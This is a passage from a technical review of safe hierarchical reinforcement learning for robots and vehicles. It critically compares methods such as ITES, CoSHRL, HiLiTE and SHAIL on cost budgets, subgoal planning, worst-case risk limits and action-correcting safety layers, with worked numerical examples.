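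They also state that the constrained agent collided less during training, which would matter more to someone training on a physical vehicle. They support this with learning curves but give no totals, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The curves also show that the unconstrained agent began to converge earlier.

Both agents succeeded on nearly every task, so this experiment can't show how a constraint affects an agent that struggles to reach the goal. In the C-shaped corridor, where the robot must first move away from its goal, a penalty on unsafe steps further discourages exploration.

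### Subgoals as an aid to training

The 2024 method *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (SPEIS) addresses this loss of exploration by training two policies. The safe policy chooses actions and is trained to stay within the cost limit, while the subgoal policy proposes intermediate targets that lead it towards goals it would otherwise rarely reach. Only the safe policy is used in execution, so the deployed agent is flat, and its results provide little evidence about how a hierarchical agent behaves once deployed.

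In a separate paper, Gorbov and other researchers present SG-Safe, a successor that also has a subgoal policy and a safe policy. On Safety Gym, it reached the goal in 87% of episodes and collided in 3%, while the best constrained single-policy method reached the goal in 40% and collided in 5%. On POLAMP, a driving simulator, SG-Safe succeeded in 90% of episodes and again collided in 3%, while no single-policy method succeeded in more than 36%.

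On Safety Gym, SG-Safe had about 3 collisions for every 100 successful trips, and the single-policy method had about 12. Their overall collision rates look similar, but more than half of the single-policy method's episodes ended with neither a success nor a collision.

SG-Safe also outperformed a planner that had full information about the environment and planned for 10 to 30 seconds per episode. The planner succeeded in 34% of episodes and collided in 51%. A planner with full information about obstacles should not collide in half its episodes, so it was probably poorly suited to the vehicle or the tasks, and beating it is weak evidence of SG-Safe's quality. The comparison with the single-policy methods is more informative. However, all these rates describe trained agents. They do not show how often SG-Safe collided during training, which is when its subgoals are supposed to help.

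### Reducing variability instead of cost

The name of one early hierarchical method suggests that it belongs with these, but it has no cost and no budget. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, start from an algorithm that learns a set of options and the choice between them at the same time. They add a term that discourages unpredictable outcomes. After each step, the agent compares what it expected with what it got:

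δ = (reward received + estimated value of what follows) − estimated value beforehand

If an option leads to predictable results, δ stays near zero. If it leads to states with unpredictable results, δ is often large, whether positive or negative. The agent maximizes its expected return minus ψ times the average of δ², where ψ sets how cautious the agent is. The penalty covers only the state and option at the start of an episode.

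Jain and colleagues first test their agent on a grid of four rooms with a patch of slippery ice. Ordinary floor gives no reward, the goal gives 50, and each step onto the ice gives a random amount between −15 and 15. Since the ice gives zero on average, an ordinary agent takes the shortest path across it. With ψ = 0.05, the agent learned to go round. The variance of the reward on the ice is 75, so the penalty for starting with a step onto it is about 3.75, which is small compared with 50 but enough to favour a detour. Maps of where the agent went show fewer visits to the ice, but the paper gives no counts.

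On three Atari games, the right amount of caution also raised the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, the average over 100 games rose from 2,285 to 2,711 with ψ = 0.10. Too much caution lowered the score sharply in Q*bert, from 16,881 without the penalty to 298 with ψ = 0.25.

This method would do nothing for the corridor robot. A step in the wall zone always has a cost of 1 and no effect on the reward, so a robot that scrapes along the wall for 200 steps in every episode is perfectly predictable, and its δ does not reflect the danger. The value of ψ also does not correspond to a number of permitted violations, so a builder who has to guarantee at most 25 unsafe steps cannot work out what value to use. The journal version, *Safe option-critic* (2021), defines safe behaviour as avoiding regions where the outcomes of actions are highly uncertain. This definition fits the method better than the name does,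 and it is a reasonable aim where danger and unpredictability go together, as they do on ice.

### A hierarchy with safety terms at both levels

The corridor experiments of Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES ("Imagine To Ensure Safety"), the most complete attempt so far to train both levels of a subgoal hierarchy under a cost budget. ITES builds on HRAC, a hierarchical algorithm whose upper level learns to set only subgoals that the lower level can reach within k steps. HRAC does not account for cost, so ITES adds two learned models and three safety terms.

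The first model is the cost model already described, which predicts the probability that a position is safe. A probability, unlike a yes or no, encourages the upper level to place subgoals farther from the wall zone rather than just outside its edge. The second is a world model, a set of eight small neural networks that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. Subgoals in the mazes are only 20 steps away, so the model doesn't need to predict far ahead, and the researchers chose a simple one that trains quickly. Training in the mazes took 24 hours on one consumer graphics card, compared with 72 hours for SafeDreamer, a flat method with a much larger world model.

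The upper level learns by minimizing

−Q(s, g) + β₁ · A(s, g) − β₂ · P(g safe) + λ · Q꜀(s, g)

where s is the current state and g the subgoal. Q estimates the task reward that will follow, A is HRAC's penalty for subgoals out of reach, and P is the cost model's output. Q꜀ estimates the cost from this decision to the end of the episode, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The weights β₁ and β₂ are constants that the designer chooses.

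The lower level has its own safety term. Starting from a real state, the lower-level policy proposes an action and the world model predicts the result, and this repeats for n imagined steps. The cost model then estimates how safe the robot's position would be after the last step, and training adjusts the policy to raise that estimate. The number n is chosen at random between 1 and k − 1, so that over many updates training covers every point on the way to a subgoal. The researchers also tried adding up the predicted danger over all the imagined steps, but this made training less stable and the agent less safe, which they attribute to exploding gradients and accumulating prediction errors.

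The published ITES algorithm takes each action straight from the lower-level policy and uses the world model only in the training updates, although the paper's introduction describes the method as checking actions in imagination before the robot executes them. ITES therefore has no way to stop the trained robot when it is about to walk into the wall zone.

In the mazes, the ant robot observes only its own coordinates, joint angles and velocities, although the paper describes the cost model as relying on local observations of obstacles. The cost model can therefore learn only which coordinates of that particular maze are dangerous. In a different maze, the robot would have to enter the wall zones again to find out where they are.

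### How much the multiplier does in ITES

The multiplier in ITES follows the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + Q꜀(s, g) − d)

This update differs from the standard one in two ways. As printed, it has a step size of 1, a hundred times larger than in the worked example. It also uses an estimate of future cost instead of the cost of whole episodes. A robot that has already reached its budget of 25 by the middle of the corridor can therefore expect to incur another 20 without raising λ. If the update draws on decisions from all parts of an episode, and the robot incurs cost at a steady rate, the average estimate is only about half the episode's total. In that case, λ would start to rise only when the cost per episode reached about 50, twice the budget.

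In the corridor, ITES ended with an average cost of 15.2, well under the budget of 25. The rule lowers λ whenever the estimate is below the budget, so by the end of training the multiplier was probably at or near zero for most of the agents. If so, the other two safety terms, which are fixed penalties, must have been mainly responsible for keeping the agents away from the walls. Gorbov and colleagues set the subgoal penalty β₂ to 800 and the weight on imagined safety to 6 in the mazes, and used 10 and 0.001 in Safety Gym. Rewards are on different scales in these tasks, so the weights are hard to compare, but they show that someone has to find suitable values for each new task, which is the guesswork the Lagrangian method was meant to remove.

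Pankayaraj and Varakantham, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, propose a hierarchical method that uses a backward cost value function to estimate the cost the agent has already accumulated on the way to its current state. Adding this to a forward estimate of the remaining cost gives the expected total for the episode, which the budget limits. They developed the method because constrained algorithms did poorly in their experiments on tasks with long episodes or rare rewards, the same difficulty that motivates ITES.

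### Results in the mazes

Gorbov and colleagues compared ITES with six flat methods. PPOLAG and TD3LAG add a Lagrange multiplier to standard algorithms, and TD3L/R adds a curriculum of intermediate targets to TD3LAG. FOCOPS and CUP first improve the policy and then move it back towards the set of policies that meet the constraint. SafeDreamer combines a Lagrange multiplier with planning in its world model. The researchers tested all seven methods in the corridor and the W-shaped maze, and measured success as the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal.

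| Method | Corridor success | Corridor cost (budget 25) | W maze success | W maze cost (budget 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 0.88 | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 0.35 | 183 ± 16.5 |
| TD3L/R | 0.38 | 83.6 ± 37.2 | 0.05 | 154 ± 13.5 |
| PPOLAG | 0.20 | 41.2 ± 1.1 | 0 | 105 ± 20.1 |
| TD3LAG | 0.13 | 133.5 ± 184.4 | 0 | 128.7 ± 210 |
| FOCOPS | 0 | 19.4 ± 50.9 | 0 | 141 ± 26 |
| SafeDreamer | 0 | 13 ± 18.1 | 0 | 216.3 ± 199 |
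| CUP | 0 | 6.8 ± 22.4 | 0 | 103.5 ± 21.5 |

In the corridor, only ITES among these methods both reaches the goal and meets the budget on average. The three flat methods that also meet the budget produced robots that mostly stood still.

The W maze results give much weaker support. Five of the six flat methods also meet the budget of 200, and all five have a lower average cost than ITES. ITES stands out only because it sometimes reaches the goal, and it still fails in about two-thirds of episodes. Its cost per successful trip is about 17 in the corridor and over 500 in the W maze. The W maze budget is also a weak test of whether the agent can respect a constraint, because it lets the robot spend 40% of its time too close to a wall.

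The evidence for ITES is stronger in a third task, in which a robot arm with seven joints pushes an object to a target. Each step in which the object is in a hazardous area adds to the cost, and an episode has only 100 steps and a cost budget of 25. ITES succeeded in 42% of episodes with an average cost of 12.8. No flat method succeeded in more than 5% of episodes, and the only one that stayed within the budget, SafeDreamer, never succeeded.

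These comparisons mix two effects, because the flat methods lack both the hierarchy and the safety terms of ITES. To separate them, Gorbov and colleagues also trained plain HRAC, which ignores cost, and HRAC-LAG, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the upper level. In the corridor, all three hierarchical agents reached the goal about equally often, so that ability comes from the hierarchy rather than from anything ITES adds.

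The advantage of ITES is its lower cost, reported as a 42% reduction. If this is relative to the final average cost of HRAC-LAG, that agent must have ended at about 26, just over the budget. An ordinary multiplier on the upper level would then have come close to meeting the budget by itself. The gap of 11 units would also be modest, given the spread of ±17.3 across the five ITES agents. In the pushing task, the safety terms also seem to have improved task performance. ITES succeeded 18% more often than HRAC, perhaps because the cost also steered the object along a better path.

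Gorbov and colleagues say they built HRAC-LAG because they found no other fully trainable method in the literature that combined safety with a hierarchy. Pankayaraj and Varakantham's method may be one, and it would have been a more demanding comparison than a baseline the team built itself. Gorbov and colleagues also ran a small comparison with Safe HIRO, a hierarchical agent that corrects unsafe actions before execution, on a driving task with its own safety score. ITES earned over three times as much reward on that task, but Safe HIRO had the better safety score.

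### Results on shorter tasks

Safety Gym's goal tasks don't need a hierarchy, since a good policy reaches a goal in 100 to 200 steps. Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES on two of them, one with the simple Point robot and one with a car, and on a harder version of the Point task that rewards the robot only when it reaches the goal. With the cost budget raised to 40, ITES had the highest reward on all three tasks, and its average cost stayed within the budget.

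| Task | ITES reward | ITES cost | FOCOPS reward | FOCOPS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 19.6 | 32.8 | 15.0 | 33.7 |
| Car | 18.3 | 21.7 | 15.2 | 31.7 |
| Point robot, reward only on arrival | 8.6 | 33.5 | 7.6 | 22.9 |

If the customary budget of 25 were applied to these results, ITES would pass only with the car. On the version with rare rewards, ITES would fail, while FOCOPS would pass with nearly as much reward as ITES. The agents trained with a budget of 40 and had no reason to stay under 25, so this comparison is not quite fair. Still, the choice of budget decides which method looks best on that task, and the experiments don't show how ITES would do if it trained with a budget of 25.

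For the car, ITES has a cost of 21.7 ± 0.6, while FOCOPS has 31.7 ± 93.5. The paper reports averages over five training runs, but five non-negative costs with a mean of 31.7 can have a standard deviation of at most about 71. The FOCOPS result in the corridor, 19.4 ± 50.9, also has too large a spread for five runs. Perhaps these spreads describe the variation between single episodes. Until it is clear what the spreads measure, the narrow ones for ITES are not good evidence that it is more reliable than the flat methods.

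In the preprint's abstract, Gorbov and colleagues claimed that ITES stayed consistently within budget across seeds, which the spread of results in the corridor contradicts. In the abstract of the journal version, from August 2026, they claim only that the mean cost per episode stays below the budget, which the preprint's numbers for the mazes and the pushing task support. They also refer to "constraint-compliant success rates". Counting only the episodes in which the robot both reaches its goal and stays within budget is a better measure for these tasks, because a robot can't score well by staying still or by moving recklessly.

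### Removing safety from one level

To find out which level matters more, Gorbov and colleagues trained two reduced versions of ITES in the corridor. The version with safety terms only on the lower level had a substantially higher cost, both in the final policy and over training. The version with safety terms only on the upper level kept most of the benefit, although its results varied more between runs, as already mentioned. The choice of subgoal therefore seems to matter more than how the robot walks to it, at least in a corridor where a badly placed subgoal leads straight into a wall.

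They also removed the upper level and trained a flat agent with imagined safety on the Point robot's task. This agent was much less safe than ITES. It could look only ten steps ahead, because the world model's predictions became unreliable beyond that, so it could not foresee hazards further along its route. ITES imagines no further ahead, but it also sets a subgoal ten steps away in this task, and its upper level estimates future cost over the rest of the episode.

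Gorbov and colleagues report both tests as learning curves with few numbers, and they tested the two levels separately in only one maze. They tested the upper level's cost estimate, which works through the multiplier, only on the Point robot's task. Nobody has yet run the corridor task without this estimate, and the final costs there suggest that the multiplier had little further effect.

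## Planning subgoals within a cost limit

In the C-shaped corridor, the upper level has to divide a limit of 25 unsafe steps among up to 25 subgoals without knowing how many the later bends will need. If it allows too many early on, too few may remain for the bends, and if it allows too few, the robot may take long detours or never arrive. ITES learns how to divide the steps through training. In other designs, the upper level searches for a whole route within the limit before the robot moves, or it checks each choice of subgoal or skill against its predicted cost.

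### Dividing one budget among many subgoals

Attaching a cost limit to each subgoal creates two problems besides the difficulty of splitting the total well. Pankayaraj and Varakantham point out that cost is usually a continuous number, so there are infinitely many combinations of subgoal and limit. A lower level that earns reward for getting closer to its subgoal may also stop short of it to keep its cost down.

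Equal shares can fail completely. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) plans routes for teams of simulated robots that share one risk budget. The budget is divided among robots instead of subgoals, but the same difficulty arises. With ten robots on hard tasks, fixed equal shares had a success rate of zero at every budget tested. The success rate was high when the planner started from equal shares and could then move budget to the robots that needed it. In the corridor, equal shares would rule out a route whose two bends need eight unsafe steps each, even though the total of 16 fits the budget.

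One of their two methods for moving the budget has each robot look for the route with the lowest sum of length and weighted risk. If the team's total risk is over budget, the planner raises the weight, and otherwise it lowers it. The weight works like a Lagrange multiplier, but the planner calculates it from predicted risks, so no robot has to exceed the budget before the weight can be adjusted. The predictions still come from training in which robots entered risky areas.

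An agent can also learn how to split the budget among subgoals, at least when the budget comes in whole units. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026), the upper level picks a subgoal, and a separate policy then decides how many units of the remaining budget to allocate to it. This policy learns from a tree search that estimates the value of the rest of the task after each allocation. The planner decides how much of this resource to use, but a limit on unsafe steps may not hold in the same way, because a robot allowed three may still take ten.

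### Searching over whole routes

A planner that adds up the predicted cost of an entire route does not have to divide the budget. Most planners in this area build on SORB, which Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine introduced in *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019). SORB itself does not account for cost. Its lower level learns to reach nearby targets and receives a reward of −1 at every step until it arrives. Without discounting, the expected total reward is minus the number of steps to the target, so the network that predicts reward also predicts distance, including detours around walls. The planner treats states that the agent visited in training as points on a map, links pairs that the network predicts to be close together, and finds the shortest path through them. The agent then heads for each point in turn.

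The easiest way to add safety is to delete dangerous links from the planner's map. In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025) train a second network to predict the cost of each link and remove any link above a cutoff. They also fine-tune the lower level with a Lagrange multiplier, so both levels take cost into account. They tested single robots on 50 hard problems in each of four simulated indoor scenes. The average cost per run was 14.6 for a flat policy and 13.7 for SORB. Fine-tuning the flat policy with a multiplier reduced its cost to 10.1, and adding planning on the pruned map reduced it to 8.7. Most of the gain in these scenes therefore came from the lower level. On a simpler two-dimensional task, the multiplier made no clear difference (4.2 with it, 4.0 without), and planning reduced the cost to 3.1.

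Feng and colleagues predict the costs on the map from the policy as it was before fine-tuning, but the robot follows the fine-tuned version. The map's costs are therefore probably too high and its distances too short. This makes the routes more cautious than necessary, which is a safer error than too little caution.

A cutoff on the cost of each link does not limit a route's total cost. A cutoff of 3 allows a route of ten links that cost 2.9 each, for a total of 29, but rules out a route whose only risk is one link of cost 4. Parimi and Williams criticize pruning links above a cutoff because some goals lie inside a hazardous area and become unreachable. Their search keeps every link, tracks the accumulated cost of each partial route, and drops the route once that cost exceeds the budget.

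Deleting links still makes sense for outcomes that are never acceptable. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) describes a planner whose map has no link into the crash state, so it cannot plan a route that ends in a collision. The robot may still collide by accident, since its movements are not perfectly predictable. The researchers compared this planner with a method that starts from optimistic cost estimates and corrects them from experience. In an early version of the study, that method's planned routes led into the crash state, because an untried action had a low estimated cost and a crashed robot has no further costs. The researchers fixed this by giving every method the crash penalty in advance. A designer could delete links that lead to collisions and budget for smaller risks.

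### How CoSHRL builds and checks a route

Lu and colleagues presented CoSHRL (Constrained Search with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning) at the AAAI conference in 2024. An earlier version of the paper, *Conditioning Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning on Flexible Constraints* (Lu, Varakantham and Sinha, 2023), calls the same design CoP-RL. Like SORB, CoSHRL puts a planner above a learned lower level, but its planner also has to keep the cost of the route within a limit.

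The lower level trains on pairs of nearby states from all over the environment and learns the quickest way between them, ignoring cost. Once this policy is fixed, another network learns to predict the cost the robot incurs on the way from one state to another. It predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of possible costs, rather than a single average, so that the planner can account for rare bad outcomes.

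The planner grows a tree of routes from the starting point. At each iteration it picks a random location and extends the tree a short distance towards it, because the learned estimates are accurate only for nearby states. It then looks for the shortest way to connect the new point to the tree. Before it adds a connection, it combines the predicted costs of all the segments back to the start and checks the total against the limit. It also reroutes existing points through the new one if that shortens their routes and passes the same check. After a branch reaches the goal, the planner keeps searching for a shorter route until its iterations run out.

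Only this search uses the limit, so an operator can change the limit without retraining the lower level. A constrained flat policy usually needs retraining for each new limit.

The printed algorithm can miss a permitted route to the goal because it keeps only one route to each point, the shortest that passes the check. Suppose the limit is 10. A short route to the middle of a maze has a cost of 8, a longer one has a cost of 0, and the final stretch to the goal always adds 5. The longer route would get the robot to the goal with a total cost of 5. But the search keeps only the short route to the middle, then rejects the final stretch because the total would be 13. Parimi and Williams avoid this by discarding a route to a point only if another is at least as short and at least as safe. The maze example seems to contradict Lu and colleagues' theorem that their search approaches the best permitted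 route as the number of samples grows.

A similar gap appears when the planner finds a shorter path to an existing point. It checks the cost up to that point, but not the cost of the branches that already continue from it. If the new path is more dangerous, a route the planner accepted earlier may now exceed the limit.

### Limiting the worst outcomes

CoSHRL can limit either a route's average cost or its conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over its worst outcomes. The designer chooses a fraction α and a limit. With α = 0.1, the average cost over the worst tenth of runs must not exceed the limit. With α = 1, CVaR is the average cost over all runs.

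Suppose a route has two segments, each of which has a cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise costs nothing. The route's expected cost is 2, well below an average limit of 10. The cost in the worst tenth of runs depends on whether both segments tend to incur costs in the same runs.

| Total cost | Probability if the segments are independent | Probability if they fail together |
|---|---|---|
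| 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If the segments fail independently, the worst tenth consists of the 1% of runs with a cost of 20 and another 9% with a cost of 10, so its average is (0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 10) / 0.1 = 11. If the segments always fail together, every run in the worst tenth has a cost of 20. With a limit of 10 and α = 0.1, the planner would accept the first segment, whose worst tenth averages exactly 10, and reject the second in either case.

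The formula that Lu and colleagues print for this check works for smoothly distributed costs but not when many runs have exactly the same cost. It averages all outcomes at or above a threshold, defined as the smallest cost that the robot exceeds with probability at most α. In the example, it gives about 10.5 for independent segments and only 2 for segments that fail together, so a planner that used it would accept the more dangerous route. Their description in words, the expected cost of the worst α share of cases, gives the correct values of 11 and 20.

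CoSHRL combines the segments' cost distributions by convolution, the standard way to find the distribution of a sum of independent quantities. Lu and colleagues do not discuss whether the costs are independent. Costs often have a shared cause. A wet floor makes every segment more slippery, and a weak motor affects the whole run. With a limit of 15, the planner in the example would assume independence, calculate 11, and accept a route whose true value might be 20.

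A builder who can't rule this out could calculate the CVaR of each segment and add them up. The sum is never lower than the CVaR of the whole route, however the segments depend on each other. In the example it is 10 + 10 = 20. But this method soon becomes too strict as segments are added. For ten such segments the sum is 100, while the route's CVaR is only about 28 if the segments are independent.

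### What CoSHRL achieved in execution

Lu and colleagues first tested CoSHRL in a maze that had walls but no hazards, so there was no cost to limit. CoSHRL reached the goal in every trial, while SORB's success rate fell further behind as the distance to the goal grew. They then added two hazardous areas, which the robot could cross at a cost of 1 per step, with the start and goal in different rooms. With cost limits of 4, 7 and 10, CoSHRL reached the goal in nearly all runs and exceeded the limit in 4%, 6% and 6% of runs, respectively. Two flat methods with cost constraints almost never reached the goal, and a flat method without constraints reached it in less than 20% of runs.

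The cost of a hazardous step was fixed in this test, so a robot that followed a route whose cost was predicted accurately would never have exceeded the limit. The runs that exceeded it must have resulted from errors in the predicted cost, deviations from the route, or the gaps in the search. Lu and colleagues suggest that prediction errors grow as the limit rises, because the robot then spends more time in the hazardous areas.

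They also built Safe-ViZDoom, a maze shaped like a clover leaf, with a hazardous area in the middle that leaves only a narrow safe passage. The agent sees first-person images instead of its coordinates. Under cost limits of 0, 4 and 8, CoSHRL succeeded in more than 95% of runs and exceeded the limit in 2%, 4% and 5%, respectively. SORB and the unconstrained flat agent exceeded a cost of 8 in more than half of their runs. The limit of 0 is the closest test of a hard constraint. Two violations in 100 runs is a good result for a learned agent working from images, but the true rate could be as high as 7%.

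In the last test, each step in a hazardous area of the first maze had a random cost of 0, 1 or 2. The researchers varied α and kept the cost limit at 10.

| Method | Average cost | Worst 90% of runs | Worst 50% | Worst 10% | Path length | Runs over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, α = 0.9 | 7.90 | 8.47 | 10.20 | 14.67 | 47.8 | 16% |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.5 | 6.68 | 7.31 | 9.20 | 13.22 | 48.6 | 11% |
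| CoSHRL, α = 0.1 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 8.86 | 12.11 | 48.6 | 7% |
| SORB | 8.06 | 8.97 | 11.54 | 15.14 | 53.0 | 30.5% |

SORB's average cost is within the limit of 10 even though the method isn't designed to limit cost, but almost a third of its runs exceed 10. The average alone shows little difference between SORB and CoSHRL with α = 0.9, although CoSHRL exceeds the limit about half as often.

CoSHRL is meant to limit the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. It keeps this average below 10 when α is 0.9 or 0.5, but when α is 0.1 the average is 12.11. Lu and colleagues call this a slight violation and attribute it to the way the network represents costs, which counts any cost above a maximum value as that maximum. If the maximum were 20, for example, a cost of 35 would count as 20. This understates the worst costs, which matter most when α is small.

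A safer route probably existed, since the planner had found routes in the same maze that met a limit of 4 when each hazardous step cost 1, the average of the random costs. But the path length hardly changed between α = 0.5 and α = 0.1, so the stricter setting had little effect on the route. The 12.11 is also uncertain because it is an average over only ten runs, the worst tenth of 100. A builder who needs this average to stay below 10 could give the planner a lower limit, such as 8, and measure the result over many more runs.

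All of these figures describe execution. The lower level learns the quickest way between states without any constraint, and the cost network has to learn from the hazardous steps that this policy takes. Lu and colleagues do not report how many hazardous steps it took. The limit can be changed later without retraining, but the initial training is as dangerous as it would be for an unconstrained agent.

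### Enforcing the limit during learning

Pankayaraj and Varakantham designed HiLiTE (Hierarchically Limited consTraint Enforcement, AAAI 2023) to enforce the limit while the agent is still learning. Its upper level picks from a small set of subgoals and is the only level with a cost limit. The lower level tries to reach each subgoal at the lowest possible cost. It earns a reward only on arrival, minus a weighted estimate of the cost.

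The upper level has to satisfy a condition at every state where it picks a subgoal:

B(s) + F(s) − c(s) ≤ d

Here B is the backward cost value for the episode so far, and F is the forward estimate for the rest. Both include c, the expected cost of pursuing the current subgoal, so the formula subtracts it once. If the corridor robot has B = 15, F = 12 and c = 2, the total is 25, which is exactly its budget. A subgoal that raised F to 20 would bring the total to 33, so the upper level should not choose it. The formula turns a limit on the whole episode into a rule the agent can apply at each decision, without assigning each subgoal a share of the budget.

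Pankayaraj and Varakantham prove that the backward value is still well defined when the upper level's decisions last for different lengths of time, and that the agent can learn it from ordinary experience. The proof assumes that every attempt at a subgoal ends after a finite number of steps.

However, B is an average over past runs, not the cost of the current run. If half of all runs reach a bend at a cost of 0 and the other half at a cost of 30, B is 15 for both. A run that arrives with 30 has already exceeded a budget of 25, but the condition still allows it 10 more. The counter that Castellano and colleagues add to the state would distinguish these runs.

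The experiments used small simulated worlds where each step on a pit or puddle has a cost of 10, so a limit of 30 allows three such steps. The comparison included two flat methods, one that also uses backward values and one based on Lyapunov functions, a tool from control theory.

| Task | Cost limit | Flat constrained methods | HiLiTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, with pits on the short route | 30 | Exceeded the limit | Met the limit with the same reward as an unconstrained hierarchy |
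| Fetch a key, then reach the goal | 60 and 90 | Met the limits with much lower reward | Met the limits with nearly the reward of an unconstrained hierarchy |
| Cross an area with puddles | 20 | Failed to reach the goal by the end | Met the limit and reached the goal |

In the puddle task, the Lyapunov method did well at first while violating the constraint, but stopped reaching the goal once it learned to comply. The limit for this task is 20 in the paper's text but 30 in the plot labels, so it is unclear which applied.

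These results are incomplete evidence about safety during training. Pankayaraj and Varakantham plot the average cost over up to 200,000 training episodes, which shows roughly when each method starts to comply. They do not report the total cost of training, the cost rate or the share of episodes over the limit. The safety guarantee they adopt from earlier work also requires accurate cost estimates, which the agent does not have at the beginning. If its networks start with estimates close to zero, every subgoal appears to be within the limit until the agent has stepped in enough pits to correct them. HiLiTE can enforce a limit during training only once these estimates are reasonably good, and nobody has measured how many violations occur before then.

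### Weighting driving skills by predicted safety

In an option hierarchy, the upper level can evaluate each skill before it starts. *SHAIL* (Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues, 2022) does this for a simulated car in a roundabout. Its agent learns from recordings of human drivers instead of a reward. A second network learns to distinguish the agent's driving from the humans', and the agent does better the harder they are to tell apart. Each skill holds the acceleration constant to bring the car to a given speed after a given time.

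The upper level multiplies its learned preference for each skill by the predicted probability that the skill is safe, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose a car's learned preferences for accelerating, holding speed and braking are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the predicted probabilities that these skills are safe are 0.1, 0.8 and 1. The products are 0.06, 0.24 and 0.10, so the car accelerates in 15% of decisions, holds speed in 60% and brakes in 25%. The weighting makes dangerous skills less likely but does not exclude them, so the car still sometimes accelerates despite a predicted 90% chance that this is unsafe.

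In their experiments, Jamgochian and colleagues used a stricter version in which the prediction is either 0 or 1. A skill counts as unsafe if the car would hit another vehicle, assuming that vehicle keeps its current velocity. The agent can't choose an unsafe skill, and it abandons a skill that becomes unsafe partway through. Hard braking is always available.

Each learned method was trained five times, and the experiments measured the share of runs without a collision. The first test used the vehicles from training, and the second used a recording of the same roundabout with new vehicles.

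| Method | Collision-free, vehicles from training | Collision-free, new vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| SHAIL | 77.7% | 64.4% |
| SHAIL without the safety check | 53.0% | 39.9% |
| Flat imitation learning | 68.3% | 51.6% |
| Rule-based driver | 66.2% | 56.3% |

Without the safety check, the hierarchical agent did worse than the flat one. It committed to a fixed acceleration and could not react when traffic changed. The check therefore corrects a problem that this hierarchy creates, and with it the hierarchical agent does better than the flat one. But the experiment does not show which part of the check matters most, because removing the check removes both the safety weighting and the ability to abandon a skill early.

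Even with the check, the car collided in 22% of runs when the other vehicles came from training and in 36% when they were new. Jamgochian and colleagues write that the safety layer can guarantee that the car executes only safe actions. That guarantee holds only if the predictions are right, and cars in a roundabout rarely keep the same velocity for long. A better predictor would help, and Jamgochian and colleagues describe theirs as a simple demonstration.

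SHAIL also has no cost budget. It evaluates each decision separately, so small risks can add up without affecting later choices. If every skill had a 2% chance of causing a collision, a trip of 50 decisions would have a 64% chance of at least one. Like the CoSHRL paper, the SHAIL paper gives no evidence about safety during training. Collisions in training reset the simulator, and the researchers do not report how many there were.

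### When the robot leaves the planned route

Planning subgoals within a cost limit suits tasks in which the hazards don't move and the robot can reliably make short trips. A warehouse robot that crosses the same building every day is a good candidate, particularly if its operator wants a strict limit when people are around and a looser one at night. The builder also needs a safe place to train the robot, such as a simulator, because the planner can't avoid hazards until it has cost estimates. CoSHRL connects only points that its lower level estimates to be close together. This reduces the risk of choosing safe but unreachable subgoals, which Gorbov and colleagues had to penalize in ITES.

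However, the limit applies only to the plan's predicted cost, which Parimi and Williams acknowledge is a stand-in for actual safety, and the robot may not follow the plan. The search may even favour dangerous shortcuts whose cost the network underestimates, because it looks for the shortest route that fits the limit.

Small deviations can also add up along the route. The planner assumes each segment starts exactly at a waypoint, but a real robot only arrives near it. A robot that arrives half a metre closer to a hazard than planned starts the next segment from a worse position and may stray further. High costs on neighbouring segments therefore tend to occur in the same run, so adding up their distributions as if they were independent understates the worst outcomes.

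One remedy is to replan from the robot's current position, using only what remains of the limit. If the limit was 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 6, its new route may cost at most 4. The builder has to decide in advance what the robot should do if no route fits. Stopping is a poor choice in a hazardous area where every time step adds to the cost. It would usually be better to take the route with the lowest predicted cost and record the violation.

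Replanning does not help if the predictions are wrong, as they may be in a new building. Parimi and Williams build their map from experience in particular scenes and warn that an unfamiliar layout could leave gaps in it or make its risk estimates unreliable. They flew small drones along planned routes in a motion-capture arena without collisions, but this was a demonstration, and they do not say how many flights it included. If a controller had a proven bound on how far it can stray from a route, the planner could keep every route at least that far from hazards, but the learned lower levels in these systems have no such bound.

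## Correcting unsafe actions before they are executed

A planner may choose a safe route, but the lower level can still stray from it. A safety layer can prevent this by replacing an unsafe action just before the motors receive it. It enforces a limit at every step rather than a budget over an episode. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez divide such limits into explicit ones, which a formula can check, and implicit ones, which require a learned function. For example, a cap on motor torque is explicit, while a minimum distance from a wall is usually implicit because the designer does not know exactly where each action will take the robot.

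### Finding the closest safe action

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, set out to prevent every violation, including those during training, in physical systems such as robots and data-centre cooling units. Their layer works with safety signals, which are measured quantities that must stay below a limit. Temperature is one example, and closeness to a wall is another. The layer predicts the next value of a signal as

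next signal ≈ c + gᵀa

where c is the current value, a is the action, and g is the sensitivity, meaning how much the signal rises for each unit of each part of the action. A small neural network calculates g from the robot's state, so the sensitivity can differ from place to place.

The researchers trained this network once for each task, before reinforcement learning began, on 1,000 episodes of random actions. Training requires only records of a state, an action and the next state. The actions can come from any source, so a builder could in principle use old logs from a human operator.

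Suppose the agent proposes action μ and the limit is C. The layer has to

minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + gᵀa ≤ C

If μ meets the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise, the closest permitted action must put the predicted signal exactly on the limit, since going any lower would change the action more than necessary. To find it, add the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

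½‖a − μ‖² + λ(c + gᵀa − C)

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = μ − λg. Substituting this into c + gᵀa = C gives

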